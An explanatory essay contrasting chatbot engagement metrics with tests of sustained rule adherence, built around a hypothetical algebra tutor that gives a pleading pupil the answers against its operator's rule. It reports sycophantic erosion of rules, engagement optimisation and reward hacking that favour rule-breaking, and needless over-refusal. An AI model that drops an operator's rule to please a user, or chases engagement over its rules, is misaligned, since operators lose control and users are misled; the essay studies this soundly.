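# Measuring conversational engagement versus measuring sustained adherence to a rule

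## What engagement scores and rule-adherence tests each record

People who build or study chatbots evaluate them in two broad ways. Engagement metrics measure users' behaviour, such as how long they talk, whether they press the thumbs-up button, and whether they come back the next day. Tests of adherence, also called instruction following, check whether the chatbot's replies still follow a rule set at the start of the conversation after ten, thirty or fifty exchanges.

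A company can compute an engagement metric without reading the chatbot's replies and score an adherence test without knowing how users felt about them. A chatbot can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, and a company that tracks only one may never notice.

### Thirty turns with a tutoring bot

In a hypothetical example, a school offers its pupils an algebra tutor that runs on a language model. The company behind the tutor (the operator) puts a system prompt before every conversation, which is text that the model receives and the pupil normally does not see. The prompt reads "Give hints, never the final answer." This instruction is a standing rule because it covers every later reply, not only the next one. Users can also set standing rules ("keep your answers short from now on"), and so can the developer of the underlying model, in a written policy on behaviour or safety.

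A fourteen-year-old brings a worksheet of equations to the tutor. Each message she sends and the reply to it together make one turn. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, instead call a single utterance a turn and the pair a round. A session is one continuous period of use by one person and may hold several conversations, though hers holds only one.

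The bot gives hints for the first seventeen turns. At turn 6, on a problem she has not yet tried, the hint is "What do you get if you subtract 7 from both sides?" At turn 11 she asks for the answer, the bot declines, and she presses thumbs-down. At turn 18 she writes that she has been at this for ages and asks the bot to just tell her. The bot writes x = 4. She is delighted and presses thumbs-up. The same thing happens at turn 23, with another thumbs-up, and at turn 27, with no vote. She closes the app after turn 30, fifty minutes in, with the worksheet finished. She comes back exactly a week later.

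Rules like this one exist outside thought experiments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example of a maths tutor with nearly the same instruction and a pupil who tries to cancel it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a deployed tutor that enforces answer-withholding reply by reply, with eight levels of permitted help.

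The main metrics would log the invented conversation as follows.

| Metric | What it counts | Over what unit | Who or what decides | Entry for this pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Turns | A session, then the average over sessions | Server log | 30 |
| Session time | Minutes of activity | A user's visit | Timestamps and a convention about silence | 50 |
| Thumbs-up rate | Positive votes | Replies that received a vote | The pupil | 2 of 3 |
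| Day-7 return | Users active on the seventh day | Users who started on the same day | Server log | Returned |
| Per-turn adherence | Replies that keep every rule then in force | All conversations, at one turn number | Code, a person or another model | Kept at turn 17, broken at turn 18 |
| Turn of first violation | Turns up to the first breach | One conversation | The same | 18 |
| Unbroken-conversation rate | Conversations with no breach so far | All conversations, up to one turn number | The same | Unbroken to turn 17, broken from then on |

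### Counting what users do

Conversation length is the simplest of these. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) formally defined it for Chai Research's social chatbots as the average number of message-and-reply pairs per session. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, uses both the average number of exchanges per session and the total number of sessions per person, since one long session and ten short ones can add up to the same number of turns. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about sports data, uses the share of sessions with at least three turns, so the pupil's fifty-minute session would count the same as someone else's three quick questions.

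Session time measures attention only indirectly, because servers record messages and cannot detect attention. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) counts a user as engaged at a given moment if she interacts within a fixed window before or after it. A pupil who works on paper for long enough therefore no longer counts as engaged, even though she is doing what the tutor is meant to help her do. More time is not obviously better, either. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

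Ratings depend heavily on which replies the denominator includes. The pupil voted on three of thirty replies and gave two a thumbs-up, so her thumbs-up rate is two thirds, and the other twenty-seven replies are not counted. Irvine and colleagues also compute star ratings over rated replies only, on a platform that requests a rating for 5% of responses. They also define a retry rate, the share of replies that users asked the chatbot to regenerate. If the pupil had pressed that button at turn 11, the log would have recorded a retry for a reply that followed the rule.

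Retention is the share of users who come back within a stated period, though some versions are stricter. Day-7 retention in *Sports Agent* counts only people who return exactly seven days after their first active date, so a pupil who came back only on the sixth and eighth days would count as lost. Retention is also slow to measure, because a thirty-day figure takes thirty days to collect and the users being compared have to stay on the same version of the chatbot throughout.

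To learn whether a new version improves any of these numbers, a company usually runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a difference between the groups to the version. *Sports Agent* instead compares thirty days in July with thirty days in October, so the sporting calendar could explain part of any change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests before a release, in which staff look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, users' choices between two replies side by side, and patterns of use.

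Developers can also use these signals to shape the chatbot's replies through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a rating or reaction from the text of the conversation. One of the recipes in Irvine and colleagues labels a reply "engaging" if the user sends at least a set number of further messages. If that number is one, the tutor's replies at turns 1 to 29 are all labelled engaging, including the three that handed over answers. The reply at turn 30 is not, because the pupil had finished the worksheet and left. The chatbot then drafts several replies at each turn and sends the one the reward model scores highest. Other systems use the score to train the chatbot. Reward models can also score qualities other than engagement. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and conformity with the Model Spec among the considerations behind its reward signals, alongside whether users like the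 answers.

### Scoring the replies against a rule

Adherence tests start from a yes-or-no mark on each reply. Write $k_{i,t} = 1$ if the reply at turn $t$ of conversation $i$ keeps every rule then in force, and $0$ if it breaks any. With $m$ conversations, per-turn adherence and the unbroken-conversation rate are

$$A_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} k_{i,t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} k_{i,1}\,k_{i,2}\cdots k_{i,t}.$$

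*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fifty-turn conversations, uses the first as its main metric. A later reply can raise this score after a lapse, but the unbroken-conversation rate cannot rise, because a single zero in a conversation keeps that conversation's product at zero.

Per-turn adherence and the unbroken-conversation rate can differ widely. If thirty conversations of thirty turns each contain exactly one breach, every one at a different turn, per-turn adherence is 29/30, or about 97%, at every turn, but the unbroken-conversation rate at turn 30 is zero. If instead one conversation breaks the rule in all thirty replies and the other twenty-nine stay clean, both measures are 97%. Which measure matters more depends on the rule. Per-turn adherence suits a rule like "answer in short paragraphs", where an occasional lapse does little harm. The unbroken-conversation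 rate matters more for a tutor that must not give away the answer to a problem, because it cannot take the answer back.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*, a benchmark of system-prompt following, fold the unbroken-conversation rate into one figure by averaging it over all turns:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t.$$

The Session Stability Rate counts only the opening run of turns in which the bot keeps the rule. In the pupil's conversation that run lasted seventeen turns, so the conversation contributes 17/30, or 57%. Over the same transcript, the bot kept the rule in 27 of its 30 replies, or 90%.

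The turn of first violation is the smallest $t$ with $k_{i,t} = 0$. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, call their version Turn of Flip and add a Number of Flip, which counts every change of side. The tutor's Number of Flip would be six, because it goes into and out of three lapses. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) reports the length of the initial run of passes, which would be 17 for this tutor if the test were long enough. Its test has five turns, as do the conversations in the Hong and Qin benchmarks, and a five-turn test would record no violations by this tutor.

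Averages of the first-violation turn can also mislead because some conversations never contain a violation. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) averages over only those conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer. A tutor that leaks the answer at turn 18 to one pupil in twenty therefore scores 18, the same as a tutor that leaks it at turn 18 to all twenty. The paper also reports the percentage of conversations with a leak, without which the average is hard to interpret.

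Li and colleagues score a rule such as "always reply in French" with a few lines of code that call a language detector. Code is less reliable for the tutor's rule, because a search for "x = 4" would flag the bot for confirming an answer that the pupil had worked out herself. Zhao and colleagues therefore use digit matching only as a first filter and pass the flagged replies to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether a reply meets a stated criterion. They revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Qin and colleagues give their judge a checklist that people wrote for each user message.

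The criterion matters at least as much as the judge. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) counts a tutor as failing if it states the answer before the pupil does, names the key method before she has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution path, even if it phrases the giveaway as a question. By that standard the hint about subtracting 7 is a violation, so the first violation in the invented conversation moves from turn 18 to turn 6, although the transcript is the same. "Never give the final answer" and "never do the pupil's thinking for her" are different rules, and the meaning of an adherence score depends on which one is chosen.

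*FIGS* (2026) argues that the Hong benchmark's single label per reply misses accommodation that builds up gradually. If the tutor's hints had gradually given away more from turn 12 to turn 17, until only the arithmetic was left, a judge applying the literal rule would still have logged six passes. Adherence scores also don't measure the quality of the tutoring, so a bot that answered every message with "Keep trying!" would score 100%.

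### Drift, erosion and a change of rule

The entry for turn 18 is a zero, and a zero can have more than one cause.

Li and colleagues describe instruction drift, in which a chatbot follows a rule less well as a conversation grows, even though no one has cancelled the rule. To measure it, they let two chatbots talk, then replace the user's message at each round with a prepared question (for the French rule, "What do you do in London as a tourist?") and check the answer. The tutor would have shown drift if the pupil had typed "next one please" at turn 18 and the bot had written out the solution.

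But she pleaded with it, which points to sycophancy. Hong and colleagues define sycophancy as conforming to the user's beliefs regardless of factual accuracy or ethical soundness; common usage also covers flattery and giving in to what the user wants. Sycophantic erosion is the loss of a standing rule through sycophancy. In the debate part of their benchmark, the user repeats one sentence of disagreement and offers no argument, so a model that changes sides has been given no reason to. *FIGS* fairly objects that such a test gives the same score to a model that resists only empty insistence and to one that would also ignore a good reason.

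The two causes can also work together. One way to test this is to send the same plea at turn 2. If the bot refuses it there but accepts it at turn 18, something about the intervening turns contributed to the breach. An ordinary log doesn't include this comparison, so it often leaves the cause unclear.

Sometimes what looks like a breach isn't one, because the user has changed the rule. Users often revise their requests, and *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) uses test conversations in which users add, amend and withdraw constraints. A model can fail by dropping a rule that is still active or by continuing to apply one that the user has withdrawn, an error the authors call relapse. A scorer who never updates the list of active rules would mark relapse as perfect adherence.

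Whether a change to a rule counts depends on who makes it. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own rules above the operator's and the operator's above the user's. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, but a user cannot override the operator. So the pupil may cancel her own request for short answers, but her plea at turn 18 does not cancel the school's rule. If the operator had written "after three failed attempts, show the solution", the same reply might have been correct. The case is less clear when a pupil sets the rule herself at turn 1 ("don't give me the answers, even if I beg") and begs at turn 18. Both messages carry the same authority, and the later one contradicts the earlier. But she anticipated begging when she set the rule, so reasonable scorers could disagree about whether giving her the answer is a breach.

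### What a rating cannot report

OpenAI notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them and "may not be aware of any developer or system messages". Most of the literature calls a developer message a system prompt. The pupil's thumbs-up at turn 18 therefore shows that she liked getting the answer, but not that the reply broke a rule, because as far as she knows there is no rule. She might guess at one from the refusal at turn 11, but she has little reason to complain, and the button gives her no way to say that a rule was broken. Votes from a million pupils would give the operator a very precise estimate of how much pupils like being told the answer, but no information about whether the tutor was supposed to tell them.

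When users set a rule themselves, they know what they asked for and can mark down a reply that ignores it. But a single vote covers everything about the reply, so a pupil who asked for short answers may well press thumbs-up on a long one that contains the solution.

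## How engagement can rise while rule-keeping falls

Engagement and adherence can move in opposite directions for four reasons. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to break a rule, even if the chatbot never changes. Following some rules makes users leave. The late turns in a log come only from users who stayed. And a company that keeps choosing the version people use most will tend to choose whatever holds their attention, which may include breaking rules.

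### More turns, more chances to fail

Let $h_t$ be the chance that a chatbot breaks its rule at turn $t$, given that it has kept the rule at every earlier turn. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, calls this chance the hazard. A conversation is unbroken after turn $t$ only if it got through every turn up to then, so the unbroken-conversation rate is a product:

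$$R_t = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t).$$

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses this formula to study how long nine language models stick to a correct answer while a scripted user argues against it.

If the hazard is 1% at every turn, 92.3% of conversations ($0.99^{8}$) are unbroken after 8 turns and 88.6% ($0.99^{12}$) after 12. A company that lengthens every conversation from 8 turns to 12 therefore goes from about 773 broken conversations in 10,000 to about 1,136. Conversation length rises by 50% and the number of broken conversations by 47%, even though the model and its 99% per-turn adherence haven't changed.

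These figures assume independence: every turn of every conversation carries the same 1% risk of a violation, whatever happened before. In practice violations often cluster, because some users push harder than others and some subjects are harder to handle. Suppose that 5% of conversations carry a 20% risk at every turn and the rest carry none. The average risk is still 1% per turn, but the number of broken conversations per 10,000 rises only from 416 at turn 8 to 466 at turn 12. Most of the high-risk conversations have already failed by turn 8, so the extra four turns break about 50 more, compared with more than 360 under independence.

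No matter how the errors cluster, the chance of at least one violation in a conversation is no greater than the sum of the chances at each turn. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over many turns, uses this limit, called the union bound. At 1% per turn, at most 1,200 of 10,000 conversations would contain a violation by turn 12. The minimum is 100, which happens if the same 100 conversations go wrong at every turn.

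*TAF-MED* (2026) tests models with users who say they intend to treat themselves medically. Across 4,000 three-turn conversations, models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of replies at turn 1, 63.0% at turn 2 and 53.1% at turn 3. If unsafe replies were independent across turns, 87% of conversations would have contained at least one, but only 71.6% did. Unsafe replies clustered in the same conversations partly because the results pool very different models. Of the conversations that began safely, 24.4% later turned unsafe with Grok 4.3 and 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

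Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found clustering in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of social behaviour such as flattery and encouraging emotional dependence. They used a simulated user to continue 270 conversations for three more turns. When the first reply had broken a given requirement, the model broke it again in 82.4% of cases. When the first reply had no violation, one still followed in 45.9%.

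Clustering doesn't change the total number of violations. At an average rate of 1% per turn, 10,000 conversations contain about 800 violations if they last 8 turns and 1,200 if they last 12. The longer conversations raise the harm by half if each violation does its own damage, as when a bot keeps flattering a user, but the increase could be much smaller if nearly all the damage comes from the first violation. Comparing two versions at the same turn number removes the effect of conversation length, but users of the version with longer conversations still see the additional violations.

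### Rules that end conversations

Some rules shorten conversations when the chatbot keeps them. In a simplified example, every user makes a request at turn 10, and the rule requires the chatbot to refuse it. Of the users it refuses, 60% leave at once. Everyone else stays for ten more turns.

A model that always refuses averages $10 + 0.4 \times 10 = 14$ turns. A model that refuses half the time averages 17, because half its conversations average 14 turns and the other half last 20. Average length is 21% higher, but adherence at the turn with the request is half as high. More generally, a model that refuses a share $r$ of these requests averages $20 - 6r$ turns, so average length rises as refusals fall and is highest, at 20 turns, when the model never keeps the rule.

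An adherence score averaged over all replies would barely show the change. The model that refuses half the time breaks the rule once in every two conversations, or once in 34 replies, so it scores 97%. The rule matters at only one turn in each conversation, and the other replies raise the average.

Real users do leave after refusals, though less dramatically. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request in one conversation and grants a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared what users did next. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal in the first reply lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

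One of those six had a positive estimate, for GPT-3.5-turbo. The users there were unusually persistent, and 78% of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. More messages after a refusal can therefore mean that users are trying to get around it.

Kireyev's method also shows how easy it is to overestimate from ordinary logs how much refusals drive users away. Users whose requests the model Koala-13b refused were 21 points less likely to continue than other users. After Kireyev adjusted for what people had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply.

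If refusals drove away 17% of users in the example instead of 60%, halving the refusals would lengthen conversations by about 5%. At 3%, the gain would be below 1%. It would be even smaller if only a few conversations triggered the rule. These figures are rough because Kireyev measured only the response to the first reply, on platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. His estimates also assume that no unmeasured difference between the prompts explains both the refusals and the departures. But large A/B tests can detect small effects, and a company that acts on them may give up a rule for slightly longer conversations.

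Ratings can have the same effect. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge a series of correct answers, wrong answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then wrong ones, then refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. When a system refused some questions, they judged its remaining answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. A company that replaced refusals with wrong answers could therefore expect higher satisfaction ratings, even from people who partly recognised that the answers were worse.

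Other rules limit engagement directly. The design code behind the *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark forbids "engagement hooks", which Huang and colleagues define as tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. If such hooks work, a chatbot will lose turns and visits when it starts keeping the rule.

### Who is left in the late turns

The departures in the refusal example also change what a log contains. The table follows 10,000 conversations with each model.

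| | Always refuses | Refuses half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Users refused at turn 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Refused users who stay | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Users who got what they asked for and stay | 0 | 5,000 |
| Average length in turns | 14 | 17 |
| Rule kept, among all conversations | 100% | 50% |
| Rule kept, among conversations that continue | 100% | 29% |

For the half-refusing model, 7,000 conversations continue, and the model kept the rule in 2,000 of them. An analyst who studied only long conversations would conclude that the model keeps the rule 29% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. A satisfaction survey at turn 15 would also be misleading, because it would miss the 3,000 people who left after a refusal, and 71% of the people still there had got what they asked for.

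Selection can also look like instruction drift. Suppose the half-refusing model always gives in to half of its users and always refuses the other half, and everyone still present repeats the request at turn 20. Adherence falls from 50% at turn 10 to 29% at turn 20 only because the mix of users has changed, since the model treats each user the same way both times.

The bias reverses when users dislike the violation. Suppose 10,000 people ask for short answers, the chatbot ignores half of the requests, and 60% of the people whose requests it ignores leave. That leaves 5,000 conversations in which it kept the rule and 2,000 in which it didn't, so measured adherence is 71%, although the true rate is again 50%. Late turns therefore understate adherence to rules that users want to escape and overstate it for rules that users want kept.

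Survival analysts normally treat conversations that end before a violation as censored, which means they count the turns observed and assume nothing about what would have come later. Li, Krishnan and Padman do this for conversations that remain correct through all eight follow-up messages. It works there because the test stops at a fixed point. In a live product, it works only if users' reasons for leaving are unrelated to the risk of a violation, which isn't the case when a user leaves because of a refusal. Two remedies are to count outcomes over every conversation that started and to use simulated users who never leave.

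Simulated users do not remove every kind of selection, because some conversations are more fragile than others. In the earlier example, where 5% of conversations carried all the risk, the hazard among unbroken conversations falls from 1% at turn 1 to 0.09% at turn 12. Although no conversation becomes safer, the hazard falls because the fragile ones break first and drop out of the calculation.

This point was central to a dispute about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failure might be roughly constant over a task. He later concluded that the risk declines as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curves behind this conclusion can't establish it, because differences between tasks can produce the same curves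 even if the risk rises within each task. Running the same task several times helps to distinguish a declining risk from differences between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent, so the tasks differed a great deal.

The same caution applies to a surprising result from Li, Krishnan and Padman. They found that an abrupt change from one user message to the next sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer, but conversations that had accumulated a lot of change were less likely to fail. They attribute the lower risk to models adapting. It could also arise partly because conversations that got through many abrupt changes were probably less likely to fail from the start.

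### Choosing whatever scores highest

Exposure, departures and selection can all make the two measures diverge without anyone trying to raise engagement. Choosing versions by their engagement also changes how the chatbot behaves. In the refusal example, five versions that refuse 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the forbidden requests average 14, 15.5, 17, 18.5 and 20 turns per conversation, respectively. A company that launches the version with the longest conversations gets the one that never keeps the rule, even though nobody decided to abandon it.

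This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between a true objective $r^*$, which developers cannot observe directly, and an observable proxy $\tilde r$. Early in training, replies that score well on the proxy also tend to be good. Further optimisation favours replies that raise $\tilde r$ without raising $r^*$. In experiments that they review, true quality eventually fell while the proxy score kept climbing. According to the survey, the same rise and fall is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that draft several replies and send the highest-scoring one, which is how Irvine and colleagues used their reward models.

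Agreeing with users is one of the easiest ways for a chatbot to raise its score. Raters may prefer replies that confirm their views, so a reward model learns to favour agreement, and a chatbot trained on that reward model learns to agree. When a user asks the chatbot to drop a standing rule, agreeing means breaking the rule, and the reward model may give a correct refusal a lower score. Repeated A/B tests also push towards agreement, but each test has a much weaker effect than training because it yields little more than a launch decision, while training can adjust a model on thousands of scored replies.

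But users don't always reward agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes accounts from people who noticed a chatbot was flattering them and withdrew. Some restricted it to practical tasks, and some stopped using AI for emotional matters. Optimising for engagement should favour agreement only as long as it gains more engagement from the users it pleases than it loses from those it puts off.

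*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that the problem can arise even at a company that wants only to make its users happy. The paper models feeds of posts or videos, but a chatbot's replies can stand in for the items. Each user has two sets of preferences. She weighs the session against other uses of her time according to her considered preferences, but her impulses make her continue whenever an item is appealing enough, much as people keep eating from a bowl of crisps.

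The model has four quantities. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the user's considered preferences, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth $W$. After each item there is a chance $q$ that she still has something to gain from continuing. And there is a chance $p$, which the paper calls moreishness, that the item triggers the impulse to take another. She first goes through the items she wants, $1/(1-q)$ of them on average, and then through $p/(1-p)$ more that she takes only on impulse. If she uses the product at all, her expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

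$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. With $W = 1$, the formulas give these results for five versions of a chatbot.

| Version | $\bar v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More useful replies to give | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
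| Harder to stop using | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Same help spread over more turns | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still to stop using | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes double the session length, but only one makes the user better off, and the company cannot tell which one from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, making the product harder to stop using lengthens sessions until the user's net benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point, she quits.

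They also prove that, in the model, if the version with the most engagement is worse for users than another version, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. A chatbot that needs several attempts to get something right can have the second fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about agents, whose repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

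Engagement does track welfare when neither fault has much room to occur. Suppose that no version has moreishness above $\alpha$, and that the value per item always lies within $\beta$ of some figure $v_0$. Then choosing the most engaging version costs the user at most

$$2\beta\,E[T^*] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

in net benefit, where $T^*$ is the session length of the version that is best for her. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, $v_0 = 3$ and an average best session of ten turns, the loss is at most about 1.2 out of a benefit of about 20. For such a product, maximising engagement is a reasonable policy. The two can also agree for a while and then part. If more appealing replies are also more valuable, making them more appealing helps the user at first, until the time she loses to impulse outweighs what she gains.

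Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out which situation it is in. It can ask users whether their time was well spent. It can count how many people choose to open the product, since in the model that decision reflects considered preferences, while session length partly reflects impulse. It can also insert a pause, and if many users leave at that point, they were probably continuing on impulse.

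However, the model is about users' welfare, and a rule may exist for other reasons, so engagement could track welfare perfectly without tracking adherence. The model fits the pupil who told her tutor not to give her the answers even if she begged, because her rule was meant to stop her impulses from overriding her considered preferences. It fits less well if she only wants to finish her homework and the rule is the school's. Her impulses and her considered preferences then both favour getting the answers, so she returns every week and her engagement accurately reflects what she wants, but the rule is still broken. The same can happen with rules that protect other people from a user.

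### When a perfect adherence score hides a bad product

Adherence scores have the opposite weakness. They measure only whether the tutor followed the rule, so they can't show that the rule was bad. Suppose a pupil solves an equation herself and asks the tutor whether $x = 4$ is right. A tutor that reads "never give the final answer" literally will decline to confirm it. The tutor gets a perfect score, but the pupil can't tell whether she has understood. If many pupils retry or leave at that point, the engagement data points to a fault in the rule, and the school can rewrite it to let the tutor confirm answers pupils found themselves.

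An adherence test can also miss needless refusals if it contains only requests that the chatbot should refuse. Nahar and colleagues cite a factual test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of made-up answers among the questions it attempted. Judged by the rule "do not make things up", it looked like the best model in the test, but it wrongly refused 56.77% of the questions it could have answered.

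A company may notice such problems from a fall in engagement after refusals, but it can't tell from that fall which refusals were needless. Users may be as likely to leave after a correct refusal as after a needless one, so someone has to read the requests. The strictest models can also be the hardest to assess. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests in Kireyev's data, and it refused so predictably that it had answered too few similar requests for comparison. He therefore couldn't estimate precisely how its refusals affected engagement.

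How a chatbot refuses matters too. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users either escalate or give up when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. It recommends acknowledging the user's position and offering a next step while still refusing. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. Kireyev found that refusals by one version of GPT-4 had a negative effect of about 17 percentage points when short and 10 when long, though the difference might reflect the requests as well as the wording.

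Better refusals could therefore recover some engagement without weakening the rule. In the refusal example, suppose the chatbot still refuses every forbidden request, but better refusals mean that only 30% of users leave instead of 60%. Conversations then average $10 + 0.7 \times 10 = 17$ turns, the same as for the model that broke the rule half the time.

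## Live A/B tests on users

A company can run an A/B test to find out whether a change to its chatbot makes people stay longer. The same test could show whether the change makes the chatbot break more rules, if someone also scores the replies each group received. In the live tests they have described, Chai Research and OpenAI counted what users did and largely did not check whether the chatbots followed their rules. Meta measured both on its character chatbots, as a later section describes.

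### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues started from GPT-J, an open language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then used a reward model to choose among the chatbot's replies, without training the chatbot further.

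The reward model learned from a collection of 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. Nobody read the replies to label them. The researchers used what they called pseudo-labels, taken from what users did next. Besides the label for continued conversation described earlier, they tried labels based on retries and on star ratings. The label that did best on retention combined continuation with the absence of a retry:

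$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user sent at least two more messages and did not retry reply } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Most of the tests had four drafts at each turn, and the user saw the one with the highest estimated probability of earning a 1.

In the algebra tutor's conversation, the refusal at turn 11 and the answer at turn 18 would both have been labelled 1. The label favours breaking a rule only if users leave or retry more often when the chatbot keeps it, but a slight difference is enough. If a hint scores 0.81 and the finished answer scores 0.84, the chatbot gives the pupil the answer.

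Irvine and colleagues tested each version on live users in up to two stages. In the first, they randomly assigned new and existing users to the chatbot with or without the reward model and compared conversation lengths over twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. Versions that beat the previous best went on to a thirty-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

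The abstract reports that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. Those two numbers don't describe the same version in the same test. The version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. The largest gain in length that the results section describes is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different base chatbot. One thirty-day experiment compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

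| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The percentages are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a rise of 30.3% means that about 13% did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the second and third rows could be due to chance. The first row's difference from the other two is less likely to be. The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, so a company choosing by conversation length would have picked it.

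A reward model that favored replies likely to get at least three out of four stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. One that favored replies likely to get all four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Since 84% of rated replies already had four stars, avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding top-rated ones.

Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% when the researchers added a one-second delay and by 6% when they added a two-second delay. A company that checks every reply against a rule before sending it could therefore lose engagement because of the delay, even if users don't object to the rule.

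Irvine and colleagues judged their versions by conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, but did not measure whether the chatbots followed rules. They could have done so, since each chatbot on the platform has a prompt telling it which character to play. In its standard form, the reward model read only the last 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so it could not favor replies for following a rule set earlier in the conversation, such as a request the user had made twenty turns before. Doubling that window changed conversation length by −0.1%, with a margin of 1.3 points, so the researchers had no reason to lengthen it based on engagement.

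The bots did not necessarily become worse at staying in character. Users may well retry replies that break character, in which case selecting against retries would have helped. Scoring a sample of transcripts from each group could have answered the question.

Chai's follow-up work has the same gap. In *Blending Is All You Need*, the system picked one of three small models at random to write each reply in a conversation. In thirty-day tests, this mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on retention and time spent. *Blending Is All You Need* concedes that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", but proposes time spent, another engagement metric, as the alternative. A character whose lines come from three different models is an obvious subject for a consistency test, but the paper evaluates the mixture only on engagement, retention and the computation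 it needs.

### Long sessions and repeat visits

Chai's experiment showed that a change to a chatbot can affect conversation length and retention very differently. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* found a related pattern in the complete logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a Microsoft social chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average.

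These data are correlational, as the study acknowledges, so they can't show that long sessions put people off coming back. Part of the pattern may be an artefact of averaging. Someone who used Zo once, for three hours, has a three-hour average, while someone with twenty sessions would have to average three hours across all of them to match it. A list of the highest averages will therefore contain many people with few sessions, even if session length has no effect on return. The definition of a session could also contribute. Microsoft started a new session after thirty minutes of silence, so an evening of chatting could count as one long session or several short ones, depending on the pauses.

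The pattern also does not hold for every kind of user. The researchers sorted people by their apparent reason for talking to Zo. Those who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 40 exchanges per session and 10 sessions, compared with 18 exchanges and 4 sessions for people who mainly wanted conversation.

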